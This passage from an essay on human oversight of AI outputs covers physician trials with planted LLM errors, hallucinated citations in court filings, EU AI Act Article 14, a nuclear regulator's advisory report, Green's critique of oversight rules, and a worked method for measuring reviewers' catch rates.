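These experiments contained far more errors than a good system would make, so they don't show how often physicians go wrong in practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, tested whether physicians were copying the model's assessments. Their notes were statistically indistinguishable from those of physicians who worked without the model, which is some evidence against wholesale copying. But the comparison included no planted errors, so it doesn't show how many the physicians would have caught.

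Better information can improve reviewing. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, with errors in three of six cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a numerical rating and a traffic light for each case, based on the average rating from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher, though the confidence interval ran from 1.4 to 13.9. Physicians could use the traffic light to see where to look, which they can't do with a general warning. But different models share many mistakes, so the light may be green for some of the most plausible errors.

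Physicians can also make too little use of good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to work on written cases with or without a language model. As *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports, the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. If that model had been the system under review, giving physicians the final say would have lost most of its advantage on these cases. Written cases suit a model better than real patients do, but a safety argument should still count the errors that reviewers introduce.

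### Invented citations in court

Court filings are a test of human review outside the laboratory, because whoever files a document is supposed to have checked it. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of court decisions about filings that contained invented material. It listed 116 cases in May 2025, according to Willison (2025), and about 712 that December, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By October 10, 2026, it listed 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill (2026).

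Nobody knows how many filings are AI-assisted, so the counts can't be used to work out what share of them contain invented citations. Some of the growth must come from more people using AI and more courts looking for the problem. The database also contains only errors that somebody noticed. In each case, the person who filed the document missed the error, and an opponent or the court caught it.

The errors in the database are probably easier to catch than the ones outside it. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) describes an analysis of 3,609 errors, of which 53% cited nonexistent cases, 26% misrepresented real cases and 20% were false quotations. An invented case is easier to expose than a misrepresented one, so courts probably miss more of the misrepresentations.

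In 60% of the American cases in that analysis, people were representing themselves. Many of them would not have known how to check a citation. A rule that makes users responsible for reviewing a model's output doesn't give them the skill to do it.

Lawyers know how to check citations but sometimes don't. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a New York trademark suit in which 14 of the 60 cases cited in a lawyer's brief did not exist. By his own account, he had put the brief through three rounds of AI review and never checked the citations himself. After warnings from the court, he filed two more documents with false citations. The judge entered a default judgment against his client and later awarded $38,877.59 in fees and costs. She objected to his refusal to verify what the AI produced, not to its use for research and writing.

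Courts have begun to write a duty to check citations into their rules. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a change that requires filings to include verification that the authorities cited "exist and are accurately cited". This is a better instruction than "review the output" because it specifies what to compare the output with.

### What Article 14 and the nuclear regulator's report ask for

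Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its outputs, override them and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on the system, which the article calls automation bias.

These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on July 27, 2026, and postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring. They start on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

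Article 14 names automation bias, but awareness of the bias is a weak remedy. The physicians in Pakistan had spent 20 hours learning about AI and how to evaluate its outputs, and bad advice still lowered their scores. Article 14 also sets no minimum for how many errors an overseer must catch. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, it generally requires at least two people to confirm a match separately. This would help with careless mistakes, but two people who compare the same pair of similar faces are likely to make the same mistake.

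Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation commissioned and published *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report by the consultancy Adelard that is advisory and creates no legal duties. Adelard says current AI applications generally lack a specification of expected behaviour, which makes hazards hard to analyse and limits what testing can achieve. Operators may therefore have to act as "intelligent supervisors" who can diagnose an AI system's failures as they emerge.

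That comes close to the job that Bainbridge considered impossible, but Adelard doesn't leave it to the operator alone. The report recommends analysing the whole system before the AI component, and using human factors methods to help operators develop appropriate trust. It covers both automated and human supervision, and how well the rest of the plant can tolerate an AI failure. It also points out that many of the proposed uses in nuclear plants are in design and maintenance, where verifying an output may be more feasible than during operation. An engineer can spend a week checking a maintenance plan, rather than the few seconds that may be available to judge a control action.

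### Green's criticism of oversight rules

Rules that require human oversight may do harm if the oversight doesn't work. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He concluded that people can't provide the oversight the policies require, and that the policies therefore help governments justify using faulty or controversial algorithms. The policies can also shift the blame for an algorithm's failures onto the front-line worker who was supposed to catch them.

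Green proposed that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the justification and evidence before the agency went ahead.

One reply is that this criticism treats people mainly as faulty error detectors. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that human variability is an "indispensable asset" without which few of the usual safety measures would work. People notice problems that nobody thought to list, which is particularly valuable when a system has no specification. A nurse may see that a recommendation makes no sense for the patient in front of her, even though it would pass every automated check. This is a reason to keep people involved, but an organisation cannot use it to estimate how many errors they will catch.

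Besides catching errors, people have to hear appeals, decide whether to suspend the system and answer for its results. Bainbridge thought people would remain involved with automated systems partly because the public would not accept high-risk systems without them. These are good reasons to require a responsible person, but they don't justify claiming that the person's presence lowers the error rate.

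A more hopeful reply is that some designs of oversight work better than others. Physicians did better with a traffic light, and people in the puzzle experiments described earlier rejected more wrong advice when they were paid and given feedback. Green could accept this, since he asks for evidence that a particular form of oversight works. His argument is strongest against rules that only require a person to be present, and the experiments with physicians and software testers support that point.

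### Measuring reviewers throughout a system's life

Even good evidence about reviewers can go out of date, because the model, the workload and the people all change. *An Updatable Process to Assess Human Interaction with Artificial Intelligence* (Post, Woods and IJtsma, 2025) proposes treating claims about how people will interact with a system as assumptions that an organisation has to monitor. The paper notes that wrong assumptions about this interaction often lead to breakdowns, and that a safety case written during design may fall short once the system is in use.

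In their process, evaluators write down each assumption with its evidence and the conditions under which it holds. Two tools, the Design Characteristics Diagram and the What's Next Diagram, help them assess whether the design lets people anticipate what the system will do and control it in various scenarios. The evaluators repeat the process over the system's life to update the evidence in the safety case, and use it between updates to detect signals that the case needs revising. Preston, Sujan and Habli have begun developing a related framework for human-centred assurance, starting with a review of 22 projects on AI, robotics and autonomous systems.

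A company could apply the same idea to its reviewers' catch rate. Suppose 4% of a tool's contract summaries omit an important clause, and the safety case depends on reviewers catching at least 80% of these omissions. The company puts 50 known omissions into the normal flow of work and removes them before anyone uses the summaries. Reviewers catch 45 of them, or 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from 79% to 96%. The assumption looks reasonable, though the company can't quite rule out a rate below 80%.

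Six months later, reviewers catch only 32 of 50 new omissions. The interval now runs from 50% to 76%, so the assumption no longer holds. If both estimates are right, the number of bad summaries that get past review has risen from 4 to about 14 in every 1,000, although the tool is no worse.

Between such tests, the company can watch for signals that are easier to collect, such as reviewers spending less time on each summary or approving more of them. A new model version, a heavier workload or a change of staff would also be a reason to test again.

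Planting errors to test reviewers has its own problems. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the computer. Extra errors may also make reviewers more vigilant than they are at the real, lower rate, so the test could overstate how well they normally catch errors. And the planted errors must be as plausible as real ones. The best source is probably errors that reviewers missed and someone else later found.

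If the catch rate stays too low, the company can give reviewers fewer outputs and more time, show them which clauses to look for, or have them write some summaries unaided to keep up their skills. If none of that works, its safety argument should assume that reviewers catch no errors, and the company should ask whether the tool is still acceptable.
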